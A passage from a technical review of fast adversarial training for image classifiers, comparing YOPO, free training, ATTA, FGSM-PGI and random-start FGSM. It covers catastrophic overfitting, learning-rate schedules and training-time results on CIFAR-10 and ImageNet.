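where A and B are positive constants and r lies between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the total number of steps grows. The second comes from the frozen gradient and grows with the number of cheap steps per full pass. It is zero for n = 1, 4B for n = 3 and 81B for n = 10, and longer training does not reduce it. For a fixed number of full passes, extra cheap steps should therefore help at first and eventually do harm.

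The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak within the radius, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many. It also excludes ReLU, a common activation function, because its slope changes abruptly at zero. Still, the results for YOPO fit the prediction. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both take 15 steps, but YOPO-3-5 reached 38.18% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and YOPO-5-3 reached 44.72%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because YOPO-5-3 also makes more full passes.

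### Free training as YOPO-m-1

With n = 1, YOPO takes one perturbation step per full pass, just as free training does. Zhang and colleagues therefore described free training with m replays as essentially YOPO-m-1. The main difference is that free training updates the weights in every replay, while YOPO updates them only after finishing with the minibatch.

The timing matters because most training uses momentum, which moves the weights along a running sum of past gradients. With the common coefficient of 0.9, each update multiplies the older gradients by 0.9 before adding the new one. After eight replays of a minibatch in free training, its gradients carry 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of the total weight in the sum. In YOPO, the minibatch contributes one combined gradient that carries 10%. Zhang and colleagues warned that building up momentum within a minibatch would cause serious overfitting, but they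 gave no measurements. Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues show little sign of this problem, since free training had a much smaller generalisation gap than PGD-10.

### YOPO's results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used a 34-layer wide residual network and a radius of 8. Zhang and colleagues ran free training with the code that Shafahi and colleagues had released.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
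|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03 | 0.00 | 233 |
| PGD-3 | 90.07 | 39.18 | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65 | 43.85 | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30 | 47.04 | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29 | 47.00 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27 | 43.04 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70 | 47.98 | 476 |

Networks trained with YOPO-5-3 were slightly more robust than those trained with PGD-10, and their training was 5.7 times as fast. But they trained for only 40 epochs, while the PGD-10 networks trained for 105. An epoch took 11.9 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 25.8 with PGD-10, so faster epochs account for a factor of 2.2 and the shorter schedule for the other 2.6. Zhang and colleagues argued that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it also trains on the intermediate perturbations, which PGD training discards. However, their table doesn't include a 40-epoch run of PGD-10, and such a run might have done as well. The longer schedule may have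 hurt the PGD-10 networks, since PGD training tends to overfit.

A test with the TRADES variant of adversarial training separates the two effects better, because every run lasted 105 epochs. With an 18-layer network, standard TRADES with ten attack steps reached 44.50% accuracy under PGD-20 in 633 minutes, and the YOPO-3-4 version reached 46.13% in 259 minutes. The weight update used only the final perturbation, so the 2.4-fold speedup came from the faster attack. The result may be hard to reproduce, since another group later reported that the released code for this version did not converge in their experiments.

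In a later version of their paper, Shafahi and colleagues responded to the comparison by pointing out that YOPO had used a wider network and larger minibatches (256 images) than they had, and that both changes increase robustness. When they used the same network and minibatch size, free training with m = 10 reached 48.03% under PGD-20 and YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98%, which leaves no evidence of a difference in robustness.

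The difference in training time is also hard to attribute to the algorithm. By Zhang and colleagues' count, YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes on each picture per epoch for 40 epochs, or 200 in total. Free training also makes 200 if its schedule corresponds to 200 ordinary epochs. The 191-minute difference may therefore be due more to software than to the first-layer steps.

### Continuing the attack in the next epoch

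Free training and YOPO build up a perturbation while one minibatch is in use. PGD training also starts afresh each time an image returns, instead of reusing the perturbation it found in the previous epoch. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, suspected that this was wasteful, because a network changes little from one epoch to the next.

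To test whether attacks carry over between epochs, Zheng and colleagues saved a network at the end of three successive epochs and used the saved versions to attack the network one epoch later. The attacks remained almost fully effective and worked better than attacks computed on separately trained networks. Zheng and colleagues then spread an attack over several epochs, taking one step on each saved version. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the accumulated perturbation raised the loss as much as a 12-step PGD attack on the final version.

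Their training method, ATTA, works as follows:

1. Start each picture with a small random perturbation.
2. When the picture comes up in training, take k attack steps from its stored perturbation, keeping the result within the radius of the clean picture.
3. Update the weights on the altered picture.
4. Store the new perturbation for the next epoch.
5. Discard all stored perturbations every ten epochs and start again.

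ATTA resets its stored perturbations because the weights change quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations less useful. ATTA-1 takes one attack step per epoch on each image, so it needs two full passes per minibatch, as FGSM training does. On CIFAR-10 its step is about half the radius, so a pixel with a clean value of 100 might move to about 104 in one epoch and 108 in the next. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel can move back. ATTA-1 can therefore correct a perturbation as PGD does, but over several epochs.

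Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU, using the original authors' code for the other methods.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.18 | 22.30 | 21.63 | 435 |
| PGD-10 | 87.49 | 47.07 | 46.77 | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.54 | 47.68 | 47.22 | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.43 | 48.24 | 47.74 | 335 |
| ATTA-1 | 85.71 | 50.96 | 48.18 | 134 |
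| ATTA-3 | 85.44 | 52.56 | 50.77 | 267 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.80 | 54.33 | 52.60 | 690 |

ATTA-1 trained 15 times as fast as PGD-10, only partly because its attack is shorter. PGD-1 also takes one attack step, but it took more than three times as long to train as ATTA-1. That difference must come from the training schedule or the software. ATTA used a 40-epoch schedule modelled on YOPO's.

The comparison with PGD-1 is more informative about robustness. ATTA-1 and PGD-1 both take one attack step per minibatch, but continuing from the stored perturbation raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 22% to 51%. ATTA-1's lead over YOPO-5-3 is less certain, since it shrank from 2.7 points to 0.4 under a 100-step test attack. The leads of ATTA-3 and ATTA-10 held up better.

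Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the same scheme. In one of their settings, each step is a tenth of the radius and the perturbations are reset every 20 epochs, so they can reach full size halfway through the cycle. They preferred this to free training because it doesn't repeat each batch several times in a row or take steps as large as the radius. On CIFAR-10, their method took up to 76% less time than training on multi-step attacks and lost less than four points of accuracy.

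### Keeping stored perturbations aligned

Reusing perturbations across epochs conflicts with data augmentation, which randomly changes training pictures to reduce overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a common procedure adds a four-pixel border to each picture, crops it to a random 32 × 32 area and mirrors it half the time. A perturbation computed for a cat's left ear in one epoch may therefore land on the background in the next.

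Zheng and colleagues solved this by recording the crop and the mirroring, then undoing both after the attack. They stored the perturbation on the padded image so that it could move with the image into the next crop. The table gives the results for ATTA-1.

| Data handling | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 82.53 | 41.64 |
| Augmentation, perturbations not realigned | 91.65 | 42.55 |
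| Augmentation, perturbations realigned | 85.71 | 50.96 |

Without realignment, the network had high clean accuracy but much lower robustness, as would be expected if the misplaced perturbations were weak. Turning augmentation off kept the perturbations in place but reduced accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

Storing perturbations is less of a problem on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. One perturbation for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 154 million values, or about 0.6 GB at 32-bit precision. The border that ATTA stores raises this to almost 1 GB. For ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, the total is about 193 billion values, or 770 GB, far more than a GPU's memory.

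Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA-2 on ImageNet with a radius of 2. Training took 97 hours on one GPU, while free training took roughly 200 GPU-hours on older hardware. ATTA-2's robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 43.51%, almost the same as the 43.40% for free training with m = 4, but its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

### Starting one step from an old perturbation

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, used stored perturbations to address catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with a single-step attack can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks during long runs. PGD-2 training did not collapse in their experiments. They viewed it as FGSM training that starts from an already adversarial perturbation, and looked for a way to get such a start without computing another gradient.

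Their method, FGSM-PGI, takes the starting perturbation from earlier training. It comes in three versions:

- **FGSM-BP** starts from the perturbations of the previous minibatch, as free training does.
- **FGSM-EP** starts from the same picture's perturbation in the previous epoch, as ATTA-1 does.
- **FGSM-MEP** also keeps a running sum of the picture's gradient signs from all earlier epochs.

In the third version, let η be the stored start, s the sign of the new pixel gradient and g the running sum. Each epoch computes

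$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi(\eta_t + \alpha s), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + s, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\eta_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The network trains on the picture altered by δ, and η is the starting point for the next epoch. The constant μ determines how quickly old signs fade, and Jia and colleagues set it to 0.3. With this value, the older signs can add up to at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on, or about 0.43, while the newest contributes 1. The older signs therefore can't reverse the newest one, so unless a gradient is exactly zero, these equations give the same perturbations as FGSM-EP. The slightly better results that Jia and colleagues reported for FGSM-MEP must then come from random variation or from code that differs from the printed equations.

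All three versions also penalise the network when its outputs for the starting and final perturbations differ, so it is harder to attribute the results to the stored perturbations alone. Without the penalty, starting from stored perturbations still prevented a collapse over 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 and took no longer than starting from random ones. But training with random starts and the penalty did not collapse either, and it produced a more robust network than any of the stored starts did without the penalty.

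FGSM-MEP stores two values, η and g, for every pixel value in the training set, which takes about 1.2 GB on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured a similar amount of extra memory for FGSM-PGI compared with a random start. Jia and colleagues used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet because it stores perturbations for one minibatch at a time.

### When recycled gradients leak information

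Reusing gradients can fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) ran into two such problems in *Fast AdvProp*, while speeding up AdvProp, a method that adds adversarial pictures to ordinary training. AdvProp is mainly meant to improve accuracy on clean and naturally distorted pictures, so their experiments do not show how well the networks resist attacks.

AdvProp trains on every clean image and its adversarial version. With a five-step attack, it needs seven times as many passes as ordinary training. Mei and colleagues made adversarial versions of only 20% of the images, using a single attack step from a random start. They also got a weight gradient from the pass that computes this step, and cut training from 105 epochs to 87 to match the compute of ordinary training.

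The first attempts were unstable because of batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values by their mean and spread. It takes these statistics from the current minibatch during training and from running averages over earlier minibatches at test time. Attacks normally use the running averages. When Mei and colleagues reused gradients from such an attack to train the weights, the loss stopped being a valid number. They suspected that the mismatch between the two sets of statistics was the cause, so they switched the attack to minibatch statistics.

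This revealed a second problem. The network classified 88.0% of the adversarial training images correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder. The same batch went through the network during the attack and again during training. Batch normalisation mixes information across a batch, so the perturbations could carry clues about the labels, and the network could learn to use those clues. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found in FGSM training.

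Mei and colleagues stopped the leak by shuffling the adversarial images between GPUs before the second pass, so that each image was normalised with a different group. Training accuracy returned to a plausible level, and accuracy on clean validation images rose from 74.5% to 75.1%. They also halved the weight of images that went through the network twice and made different layers update at more similar speeds. The final version reached 76.5% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training with the same amount of computation and 77.0% for the original AdvProp with seven times as much.

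## A single step from a random start: the 2020 result of Wong, Rice and Kolter

Free training, ATTA and FGSM-PGI all start their attacks from a perturbation left over from earlier training. In 2020, Wong and colleagues found that random noise can replace it. They trained CIFAR-10 networks using a single FGSM step from a random point within the radius, and the networks resisted a 50-step attack. Most researchers had thought single-step training could not achieve this.

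### The clue in free training

Wong and colleagues began by asking why free training produces networks that resist PGD attacks, when FGSM training, which closely resembles it, had not.

FGSM training starts its step at the clean image, whereas free training starts from the perturbation of the previous minibatch. That perturbation was computed for unrelated images, so Wong and colleagues guessed that it helps only because it isn't zero. Shafahi and colleagues had already found that random starts work about as well in free training. Wong and colleagues tried random starts in plain FGSM training, which does not repeat minibatches.

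### The algorithm

Random-start FGSM training handles each minibatch in four steps:

1. Draw every value of a starting perturbation δ₀ at random, with equal probability anywhere between −ε and ε.
2. Run a full pass on the pictures x + δ₀ to get the pixel gradients.
3. Move every value of the perturbation by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the result to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Run a second full pass on the altered pictures and update the weights.

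The perturbation used for the weight update is

$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta_0,\, y)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big), \qquad \delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

Training with a single FGSM step from a random start takes two full passes per minibatch, the same as FGSM training from the clean image. Wong and colleagues recommended a step size α of 1.25ε, which is 10 when ε is 8.

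Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 100 and a positive gradient. If its random start is −6, the first pass uses a value of 94 and the step raises it to 104. If its start is +1, the step raises it from 101 to 111, and clipping returns it to 108. Any start of −2 or higher ends at the full radius of 8. Those starts cover 10 of the 16 units in the starting range, so 62.5% of pixel values end at the full radius and the rest end between 2 and 8 units from their clean values.

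With a step of 8, half of the values end at the edge. With a step of 16 they all do, so the random start affects only where training computes the gradient, and the final perturbation is +8 or −8 everywhere, as in ordinary FGSM.

### Starts and steps on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 30 epochs with a radius of 8, changing only the attack's starting point or step size. They tested each version with PGD-50 and ten restarts. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

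| Start | Step | Clean | PGD-50, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from zero to 44% and left clean accuracy almost the same. Starting from random noise worked slightly better than starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation, which supports the guess that free training gains nothing from the content of the perturbation it carries over. Lengthening the step to 10 raised robust accuracy by two points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

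The last row shows that training with a random start can still fail. When Wong and colleagues varied the step size from 1 to 16, robust accuracy rose up to a step of 10 but fell to zero for steps above 11. The best step size was therefore very close to those that failed completely, which leaves little margin for error when a developer changes the network, the data or the schedule.

### An earlier random step: R+FGSM

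Tramèr and colleagues had already put a random step before FGSM in 2017, mainly to build a better attack. Their method, R+FGSM, moves every pixel value up or down at random by α and then moves it by ε − α along the sign of the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\text{noise}), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,\, x',\, y)\big)$$

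The random step moves the input out of the sharply curved region around the clean image, where the gradients of an FGSM-trained network are misleading. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Kurakin's adversarially trained ImageNet model, with α at half the radius and a gradient step towards the least likely class. Adding the random step raised the model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so a random first step worked better on this model than one that followed the gradient. On an ordinary network of the same design, two gradient steps worked better.

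R+FGSM was less successful as a training method. A network trained with it for 100 epochs on MNIST correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images but only 18.0% of PGD-20 images.

Wong and colleagues looked for the reason in two differences between R+FGSM and their own method. With α at half the radius, R+FGSM starts every pixel exactly half a radius above or below its clean value, while their method can start it anywhere in the allowed range. R+FGSM's gradient step is also only half the radius. They tried all four combinations of starting point and step size on MNIST, with ten runs each, using a radius of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

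| Random start | Gradient step | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.15 | 34.58 | 36.06 |
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 | 32.48 |
| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 | 10.40 |
| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 | 0.75 |

The choice of start matters more than the step size. Spreading the start over the whole range adds 38 points with the short gradient step and 60 with the long one, while the long step helps only when the start is spread out. The standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 35 means that some R+FGSM runs produced fairly robust networks while others produced ones with little or no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues reported only one network, so their result of 18.0% doesn't show how much depended on chance.

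### Exact verification on MNIST

FGSM training had produced gradient masking before, so a good score under PGD was not enough to convince sceptics. Wong and colleagues therefore also used a method that does not depend on any attack. A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and the network is linear once the case is fixed for every unit. A mixed-integer linear program represents each unit's two cases with a variable that is 0 or 1. For each test picture, a solver can then either find an allowed perturbation that changes the predicted class or prove that none exists.

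They trained two small convolutional networks with a radius of 0.3, one with random-start FGSM and the other with PGD-40.

| Training | Clean | PGD, radius 0.1 | Verified, radius 0.1 | PGD, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 99.20 | 97.66 | 96.7 | 89.90 |
| Random-start FGSM | 99.20 | 97.53 | 96.8 | 88.77 |

At a radius of 0.1, the two networks are equally robust, because no attack can reduce their accuracy below the verified figures. The PGD attack overestimated their robustness by less than one point.

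However, 0.1 is only a third of the radius used in training. At 0.3 the program was too large to solve in a reasonable time, and verifying the CIFAR-10 networks was also infeasible. Croce and Hein later reported that AutoAttack at 0.3 reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network released by Wong and colleagues to 82.93%, 5.8 points below the original figure. The accuracy of the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell by only 1.1 points, to 88.50%.

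Most of the drop came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. It reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by 3.3 points more than the best gradient attack did, which could be a sign of gradient masking. But it also reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 2.0 points more than the gradient attacks did, so the evidence for masking is weak.

### Catastrophic overfitting

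Wong and colleagues plotted the network's error rates during FGSM training from the clean image and found that it became reasonably robust to PGD before ending with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. It lost all of this robustness within a couple of epochs, while its error rate on FGSM images fell. They called this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such run with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than the loss under FGSM, so a single step was almost as strong an attack as many small ones.

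The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, looks like the final network from such a run. Earlier researchers may have had robust networks partway through training but missed them because they tested only the finished ones.

Starting at the clean image and taking too long a step can both cause a collapse, and Wong and colleagues found that some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs also made one more likely. The notes published with their code, copied in the entry *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, also warn against long training that ends with very small learning rates. *SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as more common in single-step training, which implies that it can also happen in multi-step training.

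### A PGD check and early stopping

The collapse affects training images as well as test images, so a developer can detect it without setting any data aside. Wong and colleagues ran a PGD-5 attack on a single training minibatch and stopped training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped, so that they could use the network as it was before the collapse.

The check adds little computation. An epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 takes 782 forward-backward passes, and a five-step attack on one minibatch adds about five. Accuracy measured on only 128 images is typically off by about four percentage points, but that is precise enough to detect a fall from 40% to zero.

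Early stopping saved some robustness in both of the settings that had collapsed:

| Start | Step | Clean, early stopping | PGD-50, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| Random | 16 | 70.93 | 40.38 |

These networks are six to seven points less robust than the one trained with a random start and a step of 10, and their clean accuracy is about 13 points lower. The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of this gap. It raises the learning rate and then lowers it to zero, and networks usually gain a lot of accuracy in the last epochs, when the updates are small. Judging by their running times, the two runs stopped roughly two-thirds of the way through and missed most of this phase.

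Training can also collapse at the recommended settings. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained with random-start FGSM on a 200-epoch schedule that cuts the learning rate in large steps. At a radius of 8, the recommended step size of 10 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting, and they had to reduce it to 7.

Even with the shorter step, robust accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 40.2%. Rice and colleagues attributed this decline to robust overfitting, which they distinguished from the sudden collapse. After a collapse, a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting makes the network less robust only on new images. The PGD check on a training minibatch cannot detect robust overfitting, so a developer who wants to stop training at the peak needs separate validation images.

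### Must training examples fill the allowed region?

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the clean image changes every pixel value by the full radius ε, and R+FGSM changes it by −ε, 0 or +ε. They argued that a network can learn to resist perturbations with just these values and remain vulnerable to everything in between. In their view, training examples must span the entire allowed region, and a uniform random start makes this possible. This would also explain why a step of 16 fails, since it pushes every value to the edge of that region.

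As evidence, they attacked a robust network and a collapsed one with PGD and plotted how far each pixel value had moved. On the robust network, most values ended near the edge of the allowed range. On the collapsed network, more ended between the clean value and the edge, where FGSM training had placed no examples. This shows where the collapsed network is vulnerable, but the pattern could be a by-product of the collapse rather than its cause.

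In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had found that one of their MNIST networks, which randomly blanked out some input pixels during training, was much less prone to the usual failure of FGSM training. They suspected that the blanking made the perturbations more varied, but adding it to three other network designs helped only marginally.

The CIFAR-10 results of Wong and colleagues also contain a counterexample. In the run that started from the previous minibatch's perturbation, the perturbation could only be −8, 0 or +8, as in free training, except at pixels close to pure black or white. R+FGSM produces the same three values, yet the network in this run reached 42.37% robust accuracy. So training examples do not seem to need intermediate values, at least on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion soon challenged the explanation with direct experiments.

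Wong and colleagues also concluded that a defender can train on rough approximations of the worst perturbation but must still test the trained model with strong attacks. This conclusion does not depend on the explanation above.

### As effective as PGD training?

Wong and colleagues wrote that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. The summary table in their code notes supports this, with robust accuracies of 46.06% for random-start FGSM, 46.33% for free training and 45.80% for PGD. But the free training and PGD figures come from the original papers, which used a different network and weaker attacks. For instance, Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained network using a 20-step attack without restarts.

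In a fairer comparison from the same paper, Wong and colleagues also trained their 18-layer network with free training and with PGD-7, using the same kind of fast learning-rate schedule, and tested both versions and their single-step version with the same attack.

| Training | Epochs | Clean | PGD-50, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, step 10 | 30 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 78.38 | 46.18 |
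| PGD-7 | 40 | 82.46 | 50.69 |

PGD-7 training gives 4.6 points more robust accuracy than random-start FGSM training and 1.4 points less clean accuracy, but takes about five times as many full passes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found nearly the same gap in robust accuracy, with five-run averages of 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 50.48% for PGD-10. The standard deviations were about 0.2 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

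The comparison with free training is more favourable. The two networks are equally robust, but the one trained with random-start FGSM is 5.4 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

Other researchers could reproduce the result, although not always reliably. Wang, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, measured 45.25% robust accuracy and 84.01% clean accuracy for random-start FGSM training with a step of 10. They also warned that the network could easily overfit to FGSM and lose its resistance to PGD, but did not report how often this happened. Their remedy was to start from a perturbation that pushes the network's outputs in a random direction. This took longer and made little difference to robust accuracy, which was between 44.05% and 45.93%.

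The released CIFAR-10 network of Wong and colleagues later had 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 41.47% for a network with free training. Those two networks have 34 layers and are much wider. Random-start FGSM training therefore nearly matched the 2017 PGD result with a smaller network, but this was partly due to the improved schedule, which also helped PGD training.

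## How many epochs each method needs

Wong and colleagues reported that random-start FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for free training. Most of that difference comes not from the attack but from two speed-ups they borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary classifiers quickly and cheaply. Both speed-ups also work with free and PGD training. When all three methods use them, the remaining difference in training time depends mainly on how many epochs each method needs.

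### A learning rate that rises and falls once

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A conventional schedule keeps it constant for many epochs and then divides it by ten, often two or three times. The cyclic schedule that Wong and colleagues used raises the rate linearly from zero to a maximum, then lowers it linearly to zero at the end of training.

*Super-Convergence* (Smith and Topin, 2017) showed how much time such a schedule can save in ordinary training. A 56-layer network reached 92.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after 10,000 weight updates, while a conventional schedule peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000. A wider network reached 91.3% in 50 epochs with the new schedule, compared with 90.3% in 800 epochs with a conventional one. These scores are modest for CIFAR-10, since the larger network that Shafahi and colleagues used reached 95.01% with ordinary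 training. The experiments therefore show that a network can reach moderate accuracy quickly, which was also Wong and colleagues' goal.

Smith and Topin argued that a very large learning rate limits overfitting, so developers who use one should weaken their other measures against overfitting. To find the largest usable rate, they started a trial run with a tiny rate, raised it steadily and noted where accuracy began to fall. Wong and colleagues looked for the highest peak rate at which the training loss did not diverge, and settled on 0.2 for FGSM and PGD training but only 0.04 for free training.

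With this schedule, a developer looking for the best number of epochs has to do a separate run for each number, rather than watch one long run. Halfway through a 30-epoch run, the learning rate is at its peak, so the network is usually much less accurate than one that has finished a 15-epoch run.

### 16-bit arithmetic

Training software normally stores weights and gradients as 32-bit numbers. Storing them in 16 bits halves the memory they take, and GPUs of the late 2010s could do 16-bit arithmetic two to eight times as fast. But 16-bit numbers are less precise. Just above 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0004 to a weight of 1 leaves the weight at 1. A thousand such updates should bring it to 1.4, but it would still be 1.

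Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, solved this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. They rounded it to 16 bits for the forward and backward computations, then applied the update to the 32-bit version. To keep very small gradients from rounding to zero, they also multiplied the loss by a constant before the backward computation and divided the weight gradients by the same constant afterwards. ResNet-50 reached 76.04% accuracy on ImageNet with this method and 75.92% with 32-bit numbers throughout. Wong and colleagues found the multiplication unnecessary for their CIFAR-10 networks and left it out.

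### The fewest epochs to reach 45%

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with each method for different numbers of epochs, repeating each run three times. They then looked for the fewest epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy against PGD-50 with ten restarts at a radius of 8. All runs used the cyclic schedule, mixed precision and one RTX 2080 Ti GPU.

| Training | Epochs | Full passes per minibatch in each epoch | Epochs × passes | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
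|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| Random-start FGSM | 15 | 2 | 30 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

PGD-7 and free training each make 31,280 full passes on a minibatch, and random-start FGSM training makes 11,730. In all three methods, one full pass on all 391 minibatches in the training set took about 13 seconds, so nearly all of the difference in training time comes from the number of passes.

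Wong and colleagues counted each replay as an epoch, so the 80 epochs of free training are 10 runs through the data with eight passes on each minibatch, the same as in PGD-7 training. Free training updates the weights on every pass, so it makes 31,280 updates to PGD-7's 3,910, but the extra updates, about 27,000, saved no time at this threshold.

### Why free training gained less from the schedule

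By this count, both methods originally trained for 205 epochs. The cyclic schedule reduced PGD-7 training by a factor of 20.5, to 10 epochs, but free training by a factor of only 2.6, to 80 epochs. Wong and colleagues concluded that free training benefits less from the cyclic schedule.

Part of the explanation is that free training had already made much of this saving. Because of the replays, its original 205 epochs were only about 26 runs through the data, and the cyclic schedule reduced those runs to 10. PGD-7 training went from 205 runs to the same 10. If a network needs to train on each picture about ten times under any method, free training had fewer runs to cut.

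The learning rate may matter too. Eight updates in a row on the same images tend to push the weights in similar directions, so eight steps at a rate of 0.04 can add up to roughly one step at 0.32. That is more than the 0.2 that PGD and FGSM training use for a minibatch, which could explain why free training diverged at higher rates.

A network may also learn less from repeated pictures than from new ones. In *Faster Neural Network Training with Data Echoing*, Choi, Passos and colleagues (2019) repeated data in ordinary training so that processors would not sit idle waiting for more. When they used each minibatch twice in a row, ResNet-50 needed about as many fresh ImageNet pictures to reach 75% accuracy as it did without repetition, so the second use added almost nothing. Their four other tasks needed less fresh data. Repetition helped more when they repeated the pictures before random cropping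 and mirroring, because the copies then differed. Free training repeats pictures after these steps, although its perturbation changes from one replay to the next.

Later experiments also found free training slower to reach a given robustness, though the margin varied. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used 72 epochs of free training to get results comparable with 30 epochs of other methods. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, trained an 18-layer network with 10 runs through the data and eight replays, as in the sweep. Free training reached 36.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.95% for 30 epochs of random-start FGSM training, which makes a quarter fewer passes. Their free training may have underperformed, since it reached only 39.02% under PGD-50, six points below the sweep's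 threshold.

In the same study, free training did far better than random-start FGSM training on a much wider 28-layer network, reaching 41.19% while FGSM training collapsed to 0.00%.

### Where the time savings came from

Wong and colleagues listed free training at 785 minutes in its original form and 20.91 minutes with the DAWNBench speed-ups, at nearly the same robust accuracy. The schedule and hardware don't explain all of this 37-fold difference, because Shafahi and colleagues had also trained a much larger network.

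Wong and colleagues also timed the original free training code on their own GPU, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes:

| Change | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code on the newer GPU | 785 minutes | 674 minutes | 1.2 |
| Fewer epochs | 205 | 96 | 2.1 |
| Faster epochs | 197.8 seconds | 13.1 seconds | 15.1 |

The last row combines the smaller network, mixed precision and different software. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, free training took 2.31 hours on the wide 28-layer network and 0.33 hours on the 18-layer one, a ratio of 7. If the ratio was similar here, mixed precision and software account for the remaining factor of about two. The smaller network therefore probably saved more time than the new schedule did.

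In the headline comparison, random-start FGSM training took 6.34 minutes and the original free training took 674 minutes on the same GPU, 106 times as long. Changes that also help free training cut its time to 17.44 minutes, which accounts for a factor of 39. The remaining factor of 2.75 is the advantage of random-start FGSM training itself.

### ImageNet in 12 hours

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs and added two more techniques from DAWNBench. They did not apply weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, to the batch normalisation layers. They also increased the image size during training, using images resized to 160 pixels for the first six epochs, images resized to 352 pixels for the next six, and whole images for the last three.

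The table gives their results after 15 epochs, alongside those of free training with m = 4. Free training ran for 92 epochs (23 passes through the data, with four replays of each minibatch) and did not use these extra techniques.

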